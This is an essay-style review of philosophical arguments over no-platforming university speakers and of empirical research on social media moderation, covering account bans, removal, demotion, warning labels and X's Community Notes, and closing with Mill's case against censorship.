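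Veber thinks the audience would learn something from a flat-earth speaker. One flat-earth book points out that sailors can see the light at Dunkirk, 194 feet high, from 28 miles away, and calculates that on a globe it should be 190 feet below the horizon. Nearly everyone knows the conclusion is wrong, but few can say where the mistake is. Finding it requires some geometry and knowledge of how refraction, tides and the atmosphere affect what sailors see. Someone who has worked this out understands the shape of the Earth better and is less likely to be taken in by a similar argument online. A listener who can't find the mistake needn't become a flat-earther, since one puzzling argument counts for little against all the other evidence.

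Veber also thinks Levy exaggerates how much an invitation shows. Universities often invite celebrities and pundits because they fill the room. In 2002 a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited Gene Ray, who called himself the wisest man on Earth, to explain his theory of the "Time Cube", apparently as a prank. Anyone who looks up the theory will stop being impressed that he spoke at MIT. A host can also prevent the misunderstanding by publicly explaining that it invited the speaker so people could practise finding the errors.

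In the journal article, Levy had written that a reputable platform "just does confer credibility on you, no matter what anyone says". Veber is right that this is too strong, as Levy's own example of the dean's cousin shows. The reason for an invitation affects what people can infer from it. If the dental school says that it deliberately invites advocates of discredited theories, the patient should stop treating its invitations as a sign of quality. But it is hard to get that explanation to everyone who hears about the invitation. A video clip of the speaker at a lectern with the university's crest may reach far more people than the university's statement.

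Veber argues that the epistemic case for no-platforming should be strongest against flat-earth theory, which is about as stupid as theories get, so if it fails there it fails everywhere. This doesn't follow, because inviting a flat-earther would also mislead people least. If someone gives the theory one chance in ten thousand, an invitation from the careful dental school in the table, or a university like it, would raise that to about six in ten thousand. If they thought a claim was 50 percent likely, the same invitation would raise their confidence to 86 percent. Veber considers whether some false views are plausible enough to seduce people and still bad enough to exclude, but denies that the usual targets are like this, partly because a host can publicise the expert consensus against them. The claim that vaccines cause autism seems to be a counterexample, given how many adults in the KFF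 survey were unsure about it.

Veber argues that people who stop a talk are paternalistic because they decide for others which arguments are worth hearing, although people differ reasonably in how they weigh the risk of error against the chance to learn something. Levy can defend a host who declines to invite a speaker, because nobody has to issue an invitation they think is misleading. But Veber's charge succeeds against protesters who stop a talk that both the host and the audience want, because they are interfering with other people's inquiry, whatever they think the invitation would show.

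### Costs on both sides

In *Weighing the costs*, the philosophers Peters and Nottelmann (2021) accept that an invitation can mislead, but they think Levy has left out three downsides of refusing a speaker.

Refusing a speaker deprives students of contact with someone who really holds the view. A lecturer could present the view instead, but people present their opponents' views badly. In three experiments with 2,734 participants in total, taking the perspective of someone on the other side before writing arguments for that side made people less open to that side. In another experiment, 47 people discussed in groups how much compensation an accident victim should get, and one member of each group, secretly working for the researchers, argued for a high sum from a script. Those who thought the dissenter meant it came up with more thoughts on both sides than those told the person was playing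 devil's advocate. Peters and Nottelmann acknowledge that this result comes from a single study. The study was also small and counted thoughts, not correct answers. Veber, who agrees that students need to face a committed opponent, thinks a good actor would be enough, and cites the philosopher William Lycan, who spent a semester energetically defending a theory of mind that he rejected.

Scholars, too, become worse at examining their own assumptions if nobody challenges them. Refusing speakers also makes the public suspect that academics exclude people for political reasons, which gives them a reason to discount everything else the university says, even when it is right. Silencing dissent damages the value of a scientific consensus in the same way.

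Levy could reply that excluding a speaker whom everyone knows to be wrong does little harm. Peters and Nottelmann answer that people are poor judges of what they know about heated subjects. In one experiment with 1,111 people, those who were good at mathematics were 45 percent more likely to solve a problem correctly when the answer suited their politics. A university may therefore be least able to assess fairly the speakers it most wants to exclude.

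Peters and Nottelmann conclude that no-platforming poses a dilemma, with good epistemic reasons on each side and no principle for weighing them. But reasons that nobody has weighed aren't necessarily equal. They list facts that would tip the balance, such as how widely people already trust the speaker, how many will hear about the event, and whether the university has welcomed similar speakers before, which would make an accusation of bias less credible. The format also matters, because a crank can take over a lecture more easily than a classroom discussion with an expert present.

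They also have no objection to refusing speakers who break the law, talk impressive nonsense or rely on manipulation instead of argument, and they think that typical Holocaust deniers, flat-earthers and climate change deniers belong in these groups. Since Levy's main example is a climate change sceptic, their disagreement with him is mostly limited to sincere and capable people who defend an unpopular position on a divisive subject. *Refusing debate* (2025), a handbook chapter on the controversy, takes a similarly mixed view, arguing that free speech doesn't require every topic to be open in every forum, but that no-platforming may have drawbacks to consider in each case.

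### Experts as gatekeepers

Simpson criticizes epistemic paternalism, but he and Amia Srinivasan have defended no-platforming, on different grounds from Levy's. They argue that a university exists to teach and do research, and that it does this by constantly excluding people because of what they say. Examiners fail theses, editors reject articles, and lecturers leave bad books off the syllabus. Simpson and Srinivasan think critics of no-platforming go wrong by treating a university like a public square, where everybody may speak.

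Simpson and Srinivasan borrow an account of academic freedom from the legal scholar Robert Post. On this account, academic freedom protects experts' control over their own subject from donors, governments and administrators, so that the public can rely on what experts say. It doesn't entitle anyone to an open debate. Simpson and Srinivasan apply the account to two easy cases. Turning away a Holocaust denier invited to address a student club doesn't restrict any historian's teaching or research, and it helps maintain the standards of history as a discipline. But if an economics department invites a competent economist who opposes progressive welfare programmes, turning the speaker away violates the academic freedom of the department's economists, even if most of them think the speaker is wrong.

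If that economist's view is false and the university knows it, Levy's argument is a reason not to invite the economist, whereas Simpson and Srinivasan would protect the invitation. One could reconcile the two arguments by saying that the invitation implies only that the economist is a competent scholar with a case worth hearing, which is true. But then an invitation misleads people only when the speaker is incompetent or dishonest, so Levy's argument does not cover every speaker whose view is false, though he says it applies to false views.

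Elford (2023) objects that Simpson and Srinivasan ask whether a speaker meets a discipline's standards when they should ask who decides. Suppose a government consulted experts and issued a list of topics that no speaker could defend on campus, such as astrology, witchcraft and the flat Earth. The list might be entirely accurate, but it would still be an attack on academic freedom, because academics would no longer be making the decision. Elford thinks students also attack academic freedom when they shut down an event, including one organised by other students. Faculty members may refuse a Holocaust denier whom a student society wants to invite, and sometimes they should.

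Simpson and Srinivasan had tentatively given students a larger role, because graduate students already teach and review papers, and undergraduates may notice prejudices that their teachers no longer see. Elford agrees that students can usefully criticise a discipline and invite speakers, but says this gives them no authority to stop other people's events. His view seems right as an account of academic freedom. It would rule out most no-platforming, since students usually lead it, but academics would keep their ordinary discretion over whom to invite.

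Veber adds that no-platforming campaigns usually rely on petitions, which generally come after somebody has invited the speaker. If an astronomy department wants to debate a flat-earther, outsiders who force it to cancel are attacking the independence that Simpson and Srinivasan want to protect. Veber also questions their view that a discipline may exclude people who reject its basic assumptions, which they call its axioms. For years, physicists who raised legitimate questions about the orthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics were told they weren't doing physics, and this held the subject back.

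### When a question is settled

Both defences of no-platforming depend on knowing which questions are closed. Levy's requires knowing that the speaker's view is false, and Simpson and Srinivasan's requires knowing that rejecting the view is part of competence in the subject. Levy says that a question doesn't reopen just because somebody disputes it, and that it is usually rational to refuse people who keep asking for a hearing for creationism. A commenter on his article pointed out that no-platformed speakers typically deny that the question is closed, and say that evidence on their side has been suppressed for political reasons. Levy replied that such people won't be satisfied until everyone agrees with them.

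That reply is fair to creationists but doesn't help distinguish them from people with a real grievance. Simpson and Srinivasan suggest asking whether qualified experts still disagree. By that test, they thought in 2018 that excluding Greer was hard to justify, because feminist scholars with similar credentials disagreed about her position and even about whether the question was open. They added that excluding her might become legitimate if all the credentialed experts came to reject her view. They also noted that disciplines can conflict. Gender studies scholars treat the moral permissibility of homosexuality as settled, while a sizeable number of philosophers and theologians still debate it, so refusing a philosopher who argues against it might support one department's standards and undermine another's.

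In *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to “Disciplinary Competence”*, the mathematician Sokal (2026) attacks the idea of counting credentialed experts. He notes that Western biology departments today rarely invite creationists, and that Soviet biology departments around 1950 rarely invited geneticists. In both cases the people in charge agreed that the outsiders were incompetent. But Western biologists reached agreement through two centuries of open argument, while the Soviet ones were following Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics was official policy and whose opponents lost their jobs or worse. Sokal calls the two cases sociologically alike but epistemically opposite. He thinks only agreement reached through open argument can settle a question, and only provisionally.

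He also accuses Simpson and Srinivasan of moving, without argument, from excluding people for bad methods to excluding them for their conclusions. Holocaust deniers fail on method because they ignore the rules for handling historical evidence, whereas Greer's critics objected to her conclusions. Sokal thinks a university may turn away a speaker who argues badly, even for a true conclusion, but should hear a well-argued case for a false one.

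His main example is a panel that the American Anthropological Association and the Canadian Anthropology Society cancelled before their joint meeting in November 2023. The speakers were going to argue that anthropology still needs the category of biological sex. The associations said that the panel contradicted "the settled science in our discipline" and would harm vulnerable members. Sokal, who shares the speakers' view that sex is binary, thinks the appeal to science was a pretext for a political decision. Three prominent anthropologists defended the cancellation, partly on scientific grounds. Whoever is right about sex, the panel's main organiser was herself an anthropologist and many biologists side with her on the subject, so the associations' statement was weak evidence that the question was settled.

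But a discipline can't wait for unanimity, since even biology has dissenters such as Michael Behe. Sokal's distinction gives a better test than a head count because it concerns how the agreement came about, including whether dissenters were refuted in print or removed from their posts, and whether anyone was free to take their side. Levy would object, as he did to Winsberg, that laypeople usually learn how an agreement came about from people they already trust.

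Some philosophers of education have begun to question whether the decision to refuse a speaker should depend at all on whether the question is settled. Experts may have settled a question that the public hasn't, as with climate change, and a university that refuses to discuss it may lose the trust of the people it most needs to persuade. Conversely, debating an open question may drive people out of the conversation. If the question is whether trans women are women, trans students who expect hostility may say nothing, so that the university hears fewer views than if it hadn't held the debate.

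The argument that a debate discourages the people it is about from speaking is hard to limit, because members of almost any group can make it, and speakers whom the university excludes will say that they have been silenced too. Declining the debate is also certain to exclude the speaker, whereas holding it only risks silencing others, and a host can reduce that risk by choosing a moderated seminar over a public debate.

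## What removing, demoting and labelling posts achieves

A university can deny a speaker one venue, but a social media company can cut a speaker off from millions of followers, or keep the account and show its posts to fewer people. Researchers have studied several such actions on a large scale. Most of these studies measured *reach* (how many people see a claim) or *engagement* (how often people like, share or comment on it), and few measured what people believed.

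### Banning accounts

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Twitter banned Donald Trump. Around the same time it banned about 70,000 other accounts, including those of well-known promoters of QAnon, the conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping elites. Stefan McCabe, David Lazer and colleagues studied the effects in a 2024 *Nature* paper that followed 599,686 American users who had posted at least one link during the election season. The 1,361 users in this panel whom Twitter banned, about 0.2 percent, had posted 24 percent of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*.

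A ban stops the banned person from posting, at least under that account. About a quarter of the users who stayed on Twitter had followed at least one banned account, and these followers retweeted less misinformation afterwards. Some QAnon supporters whom Twitter hadn't banned also left.

Twitter didn't choose the accounts or the date at random in this natural experiment, however, and the attack on the Capitol could have changed what people shared even if Twitter had banned nobody. The attack may have shocked some users into caution, and there was less point in claiming the election was stolen once Joe Biden took office on 20 January. According to Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, McCabe's team said that it could not reliably identify the size of the effect. The team also warned that the result might not hold for other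 platforms or events.

The bans look less successful over a longer period. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. After the bans, the community that had included Trump produced a much smaller share of the tweets. But two neighbouring communities, of right-wing influencers and right-wing commentators, produced a much larger share than their earlier trends predicted, and their tweets drew more retweets per follower. The links they posted also led to less reliable websites. On Twitter anyone can retweet anyone, so other accounts can take over a banned account's audience.

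These results don't contradict McCabe's. His team counted links to misinformation sites around the time of the bans, while Broniatowski's counted tweets about vaccines over nearly two years. A community's share of the tweets can also rise because other people lose interest, as many probably did after they were vaccinated.

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had described their politics in a survey. They judged each account's leaning from the news sites it linked to. Users became more extreme just after Twitter's post-January 6 bans, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*, and then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Similar accounts on Reddit became less extreme at once and showed no later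 trend, so the news alone is unlikely to explain what happened on Twitter. But 443 of the Twitter accounts were no longer active when the researchers last checked, and a disproportionate share of these belonged to conservatives. Buntain and Snegovaya say it is unclear how much of the drift these departures explain.

### Removing false claims about vaccines

In December 2020, as the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about them, along with accounts that kept posting such claims. In February 2021 it extended the rule to misinformation about all vaccines. In *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023), Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues tracked 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used the year up to mid-November 2020 to project what would have happened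 without the policy, and compared the projection with what happened over the next fifteen months.

| | Posts, compared with the projection | Likes, comments, shares and other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% fewer | No clear change |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% fewer | 33% more |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Pro-vaccine groups | No clear change | No clear change |

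Facebook removed a great deal of anti-vaccine material, but people engaged with such material about as much as before. The remaining material was in some ways worse. Claims of severe reactions to the vaccine made up more of the discussion on anti-vaccine pages, and posts in anti-vaccine groups were more likely to link to websites with a poor record for accuracy.

Broniatowski and his co-authors blame Facebook's design. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group, and a page can administer groups. Posts from both appear in people's news feeds, and Facebook ranks posts partly by how many reactions they get. If Facebook deletes a campaigner's page, the campaigner's followers may still belong to a group where members post the same videos, and their reactions push those videos up in other people's feeds. Allied pages also link to one another, so a reader who loses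 one page can easily find the next. The researchers' simulation of the system matched events best when they assumed that readers had moved to the surviving pages and groups instead of losing interest.

The policy's effect is hard to judge because it began just as the vaccines arrived, when people had far more reason to argue about them than in the year before. Without the policy, engagement might have risen much further. Comparing anti-vaccine pages and groups with pro-vaccine ones corrects for this only if the news affected both sides equally, and in that comparison the 33 percent rise in the anti-vaccine groups is no longer statistically significant. The researchers also had no data on how many people saw the posts or what those people believed.

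Twitter's record is similar. It began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, and in March 2021 it introduced a "five strikes" rule, under which repeat offenders eventually lost their accounts. Because the two policies began at different times, Broniatowski and colleagues could examine them separately. They found that during the five-strikes period, the most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets about the vaccines, but their retweets per follower were about 40 percent higher than expected from earlier trends. The share of vaccine tweets from all sceptical communities rose from about 25 percent before the policies to about 60 percent by the end of 2022.

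They also wrote more about civil liberties and politics, which may be a sign of *reactance*, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. The researchers call this tentative. They claim only that the figures are hard to reconcile with a policy that worked, not that the policies caused the increases.

Removal seems to work better against automated accounts, or bots. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, studied tweets by Americans from 2011 to 2021 that supported 81 false claims about cancer, such as that marijuana cures it. Software classified roughly half the accounts as bots, and these produced 59 percent of the activity. They then estimated what changed when Twitter began removing malicious accounts in 2017, reducing the visibility of suspicious ones in 2018 and adding labels and other context in 2020.

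| Twitter's measure | Change in the number of bots | Change in the number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Down 84% | Not significant |
| Demotion | Down 87% | Not significant |
| Labels and information | Down 72% | Not significant |

The estimates for people in the last column are too imprecise to show that people ignored the measures. For labels, they are compatible with anything from an 85 percent fall to nearly a doubling. The software also couldn't score accounts that Twitter had already suspended, which were 14 percent of those supporting the claims, so the comparison leaves out the people on whom Twitter acted most directly. Any other change on Twitter around the same dates would also count as an effect of the measures. Since bots have no beliefs to correct, removing them does good only to the extent that people would have read and believed their posts.

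### How many removals are mistakes

Platforms handle so many posts that they need software to find the false ones, and even a fairly accurate filter makes many mistakes when most posts are true. Suppose 1 percent of a million posts are false, and a filter catches 90 percent of the false posts but wrongly flags 2 percent of the true ones. If the platform removes every flagged post, it removes 9,000 of the 10,000 false posts and 19,800 of the 990,000 true ones, so about 69 percent of its removals are mistakes.

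The proportion depends heavily on where the platform uses the filter. In Science Feedback's European sample, 15 percent of Facebook posts on topics such as health and the war in Ukraine were false or misleading. The table applies the same filter to a million posts, 15 percent of which are false or misleading.

| | 1% of posts are false | 15% of posts are false |
|---|---|---|
| False posts removed | 9,000 | 135,000 |
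| True posts removed | 19,800 | 17,000 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 69% | 11% |

A platform can therefore avoid many mistakes by restricting its filter to risky topics or having people check what it flags. If 1 percent of posts are false, the filter would have to flag fewer than about 0.9 percent of true posts for most of its removals to be correct, which is demanding. The software that Karami and colleagues trained to recognise tweets supporting cancer misinformation classified about 80 percent of tweets correctly, even though it covered a single subject and a person had labelled 2,000 examples for it.

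Facebook's vaccine policy appears to have led to such errors. By February 2022, 65 of the 206 anti-vaccine pages and groups in the sample had disappeared, but so had 15 of the 110 pro-vaccine ones. Some of the pro-vaccine ones may have broken other rules. A parent who saw a page run by doctors vanish could not tell whether it had, and would have lost a reliable source either way.

A platform does less harm by mistakenly labelling a true post than by removing or demoting it, because people can still read the post and its author can see the label and object to it.

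### Changing what the feed shows

Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, so they could test changes in reach against control groups. For one sample of users, they replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). For another, they hid all reshared posts (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, 2023). In a third experiment, they showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). The table adds an experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues from around the same election, which comes closest to demoting misinformation.

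| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what they saw | Effect on knowledge and attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and more untrustworthy content | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Less news knowledge, no significant change in attitudes |
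| A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | More from the other side, less incivility | No measurable change, including in belief in false claims |
| 70% less from untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 | Less untrustworthy content | No measurable change in any of ten outcomes |

Hiding reshared posts was the only measure that changed what people knew, and it left them worse informed. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* notes that removing reshares cut the proportion of content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third. But Andrew Guess, who led the study of reshares, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so people who see it end up better informed on balance. Acerbi and colleagues' model points to this risk, since a measure that blocks a little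 false news and much more true news can easily do net harm.

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, leaving Facebook also made people less informed about the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment, in which people who left lost some political knowledge but knew no less about sport and entertainment.

The chronological feed also showed people more untrustworthy content, which suggests that Facebook's ranking had been holding it down. But Meta had tightened the ranking during the experiment. Around the beginning of November 2020, it began introducing 63 emergency changes designed to make untrustworthy election news less visible. These changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 percent, according to University College Dublin's summary of work by the critics Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors. The control group therefore had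 an unusually strict version of the feed, so the comparison makes Facebook's ordinary ranking look better than it was.

If the critics are right, their argument also supports demotion, because it means a company can reduce the reach of misinformation within weeks. The experiments don't show whether this changes anyone's mind. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* adds that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking.

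Because such experiments measure individual users, they can't show how a change would affect a whole debate. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate this with a model of Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and another determines whether the user retweets them. A chronological feed changes the first part, while accuracy prompts change the second.

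In every simulated run, giving everyone a chronological feed spread each user's attention over more accounts and increased the overlap between different accounts' audiences. Accuracy prompts left the separation between audiences unchanged and narrowed users' attention very slightly. The model's design partly explains this difference, because the prompts affected only posts from untrustworthy sources, while the chronological feed affected all posts. The model also assumes that people with a chronological feed see only accounts they retweeted the month before. It has no variable for belief or accuracy, so a more mixed debate in the model could still contain as many false claims. Facebook's real chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content and more posts from moderate friends.

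### Warning labels

Unlike the feed experiments, experiments with labels have found clear effects on belief. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Some participants saw true and false headlines without labels, and others saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in the false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent. Even among people who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 12.9 percent and willingness to share by 16.7 percent.

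Both figures fit Levy's view that people weigh a recommendation by how much they trust its source. But the smaller effect suggests that campaigns can still influence some people who distrust official sources.

Platforms, however, label a far smaller share of false posts than researchers did in these experiments, and people may treat a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Pennycook and colleagues called this the *implied truth effect* in 2020, after finding that people rated unlabelled false headlines as more accurate when other false headlines carried warnings. The inference is reasonable for someone who overestimates how many false posts fact-checkers catch. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are false and a reader assumes that fact-checkers label half of them. The reader will think that 10 of the 90 unlabelled posts, or 11 percent, are false. If fact-checkers have labelled only one, the true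 figure is 19 of 99, or 19 percent.

Evidence on labelling political tweets is contradictory. Karami and colleagues cite one study in which flags could reduce the spread of false news and another, by Chipidza and Yan, in which flagging was counterproductive.

### Notes that opposing raters both find helpful

Professional fact-checkers are slow, and many people distrust them. X's Community Notes relies on volunteers instead. A volunteer writes a short note giving context for a post, and other volunteers rate how helpful it is. X shows the note to everybody only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In a simple majority vote, the larger side could approve whatever notes suited it.

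X's published algorithm counts a rating as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then searches for the numbers that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater *u* is. The viewpoint of the rater is *f*ᵤ and that of the note *n* is *f*ₙ, so their product is large when the two match and negative when they clash. The term *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The program infers viewpoints from the pattern of agreement in the ratings, without being given labels for who is on the left or the right. It also penalises large values of *i*ₙ more heavily than large viewpoint values, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared opinions where it can.

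The basic threshold in X's guide has long been an *i*ₙ of 0.40, though X has added other checks and revised them repeatedly. Suppose the baseline and the raters' generosity add up to 0.3, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Ignoring the penalties, two notes might score as follows.

| | Average rating from the +1 side | Average rating from the −1 side | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
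|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | No |

If 90 of the 100 raters belong to the +1 side, Note B has the higher average rating, 0.91 against 0.80. It still fails, because its support comes almost entirely from one side.

Requiring raters from opposing sides to agree before a note passes avoids having to decide who counts as an expert, which is the hardest step in curation. But a false note could pass if both sides shared the mistake. An accurate note saying that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism will fail if one side consistently rates such notes unhelpful, so the system may work least well on the subjects that divide people most.

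Community notes slow the spread of the posts they appear on. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) examined about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared each post that had a visible note with a combination of similar posts that had none. After a note appeared, a post received about 46 percent fewer reposts and 14 percent fewer views than they estimated it would have without the note. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only about 11 percent for reposts and 6 percent for views.

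Delay explains the gap between those figures. If a note removes 46 percent of later reposts but only 11 percent of the total, roughly three-quarters of the reposts must have been made before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that X had published fewer than 10 percent of about 1.7 million proposed notes. The average wait for published notes had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. A few notes published months late inflate such an average, but many false posts attract most of their readers on the first day.

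In July 2025 X began letting AI programs, as well as people, write Community Notes. That speeds up the writing, but human volunteers still have to rate the notes. A higher rating threshold would let fewer bad notes through but delay good ones, so X can't improve both accuracy and speed by changing the threshold alone.

Some evidence suggests that notes affect judgment as well as sharing. In a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that people trusted notes explaining what was wrong with a post more than simple warning flags, and that the notes helped them recognise misleading posts. The experiment showed notes immediately, so it measures their effect on people who see them in time.

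### Where banned users and their readers go

People who lose an account or a favourite page can move to another platform. After Facebook and other companies began removing vaccine misinformation, links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which have looser rules, became about three times as common on the anti-vaccine Facebook pages and groups that Broniatowski and colleagues followed. When Parler, a network popular with Trump supporters, went offline in January and February 2021, Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe networks rose.

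Manoel Ribeiro, who researches content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that the study of Twitter's bans was methodologically strong, but that less misinformation on Twitter might mean more of it elsewhere. Defenders of bans answer that alternative platforms have much smaller audiences. A campaigner who moves to Gab keeps the most committed followers but loses casual readers, the people a false claim might still persuade. The committed followers may then hear fewer objections. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of each group and how far its members could still change their minds, which studies of a single platform can't measure.

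Sudden censorship can also lead people to material they would never have looked for. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) showed that the block prompted millions of users to regain access through virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country. These networks also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked. The users had shown little interest in politics, but they went on to join Twitter and Facebook, follow Chinese activists and read blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

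Hobbs and Roberts argue that people learn to evade censorship when they lose something they are used to. People who never had access to a site feel no such loss. Removing posts from a platform restricts access much less than a national firewall does, but it can also prompt people to look elsewhere. Someone who follows a link to BitChute to watch one deleted video about vaccines will find many more there. Demotion is less likely to drive people elsewhere because few of them notice it.

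## Who decides which views get a hearing

Before a platform can remove or demote false posts, somebody has to decide which posts are false. In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it would remove. In May it took the claim off the list because scientists and governments were still investigating where the virus came from. People who decide what others may hear can make honest mistakes like this one, or abuse their power.

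### Mill's argument

The classic case against silencing anyone is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill first considers the possibility that the silenced view is true. The people who suppress it are sure it is false, but they could be wrong, and suppressing it settles the question for everyone else and removes the means of finding out. Mill calls this "an assumption of infallibility". He notes that people readily admit that they are fallible but almost never doubt a particular opinion they feel sure of. They rely on what "the world" thinks, which for each of them means their own party, church or class. Mill adds that the same causes that make someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist in Peking.

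Like Mill, Levy thinks that people's beliefs depend on where they happen to be. Mill takes this as a reason to deny anyone the power to close off those surroundings, while Levy takes it as a reason for someone to improve them.

Mill then argues that a silenced view, even if false, will often contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They won't know the reasons for it, and may abandon it at the first plausible objection. A parent who has heard only that the MMR vaccine is safe, and never why some people came to doubt it, is badly prepared for a persuasive video against it. Veber makes a similar case for inviting a flat-earther.

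Mill doesn't assume that the truth will win. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He also thinks that on any question whose answer isn't obvious, ninety-nine people in a hundred can't judge it. His case rests on the claim that people can correct their mistakes, but only if they hear what is wrong with their opinions.

Mill considers the objection that governments impose taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, which nobody thinks they should stop doing, so they should also be free to act on their judgment that an opinion is dangerous. He answers that treating an opinion as true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, is different from treating it as true in order to prevent people from refuting it. A health department that vaccinates children relies on the first kind of confidence. If it banned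 criticism of the vaccine, it would lose its best reason for thinking the vaccine safe, and so would parents who learned that dissenting doctors couldn't publish.

Some defenders of censorship say that a belief needs protection because it is useful, whether or not it is certain. Mill replies that people can be as wrong about a belief's usefulness as about its truth, so the censors would still need to be infallible.

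Mill's argument is strongest against prohibition and barely applies to labels. Removal from a single platform falls in between. Levy could say that scientists will go on testing a claim about vaccines even if it disappears from Facebook. But Mill also cared about ordinary listeners. He admitted that open debate often makes committed partisans more extreme, and thought it did the most good for calmer bystanders. These bystanders may be the casual readers a campaigner loses after being banned from a platform.

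### When gatekeepers erred, and when nobody kept the gate

From January 2020, Facebook deleted posts about false cures for COVID-19 and demoted what it called "conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In February 2021 it adopted a stricter rule against claims that the virus was man-made. Many people on both sides confused this with the separate claim that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. On 26 May 2021 President Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the origin, and Facebook dropped its rule the same day. The agencies disagreed, and the question is still open.

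Facebook's ban on claims about the virus's origin would have been a mistake even if the virus turned out to be natural, because it treated an open question as closed. The ban also had little benefit, since a mistaken belief about the origin was unlikely to hurt anyone that week. Facebook had good reason to act quickly on false cures, because someone who believes in one may poison themselves the same evening.

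Within four months, Facebook reversed its ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made, partly because scientists and journalists could still discuss the virus's origin elsewhere. In May 2021, for example, eighteen scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident.

Doctors were slow to accept that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from the late 1950s, and a disciplinary committee fined him in 1968. In Australia, Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria in stomach samples in 1979 and began working with Barry Marshall two years later. A conference turned down their work in 1983, but *The Lancet* published it soon afterwards. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and his stomach became inflamed. An American expert panel recommended antibiotics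 for infected ulcer patients in 1994, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The sceptics had some evidence on their side. In 1954 an American doctor examined samples from more than a thousand stomachs and found no bacteria, probably because he used an unsuitable stain. It was reasonable to ask for better evidence, but not to fine Lykoudis, even though he hadn't run controlled trials. If a platform in 1984 had demoted health claims that contradicted the medical consensus, it would have demoted Marshall's, and patients might have waited even longer for effective treatment. Not every lone dissenter is right, as Marshall was. He persuaded his colleagues with evidence, which he could do because one journal's gatekeepers disagreed with the conference's.

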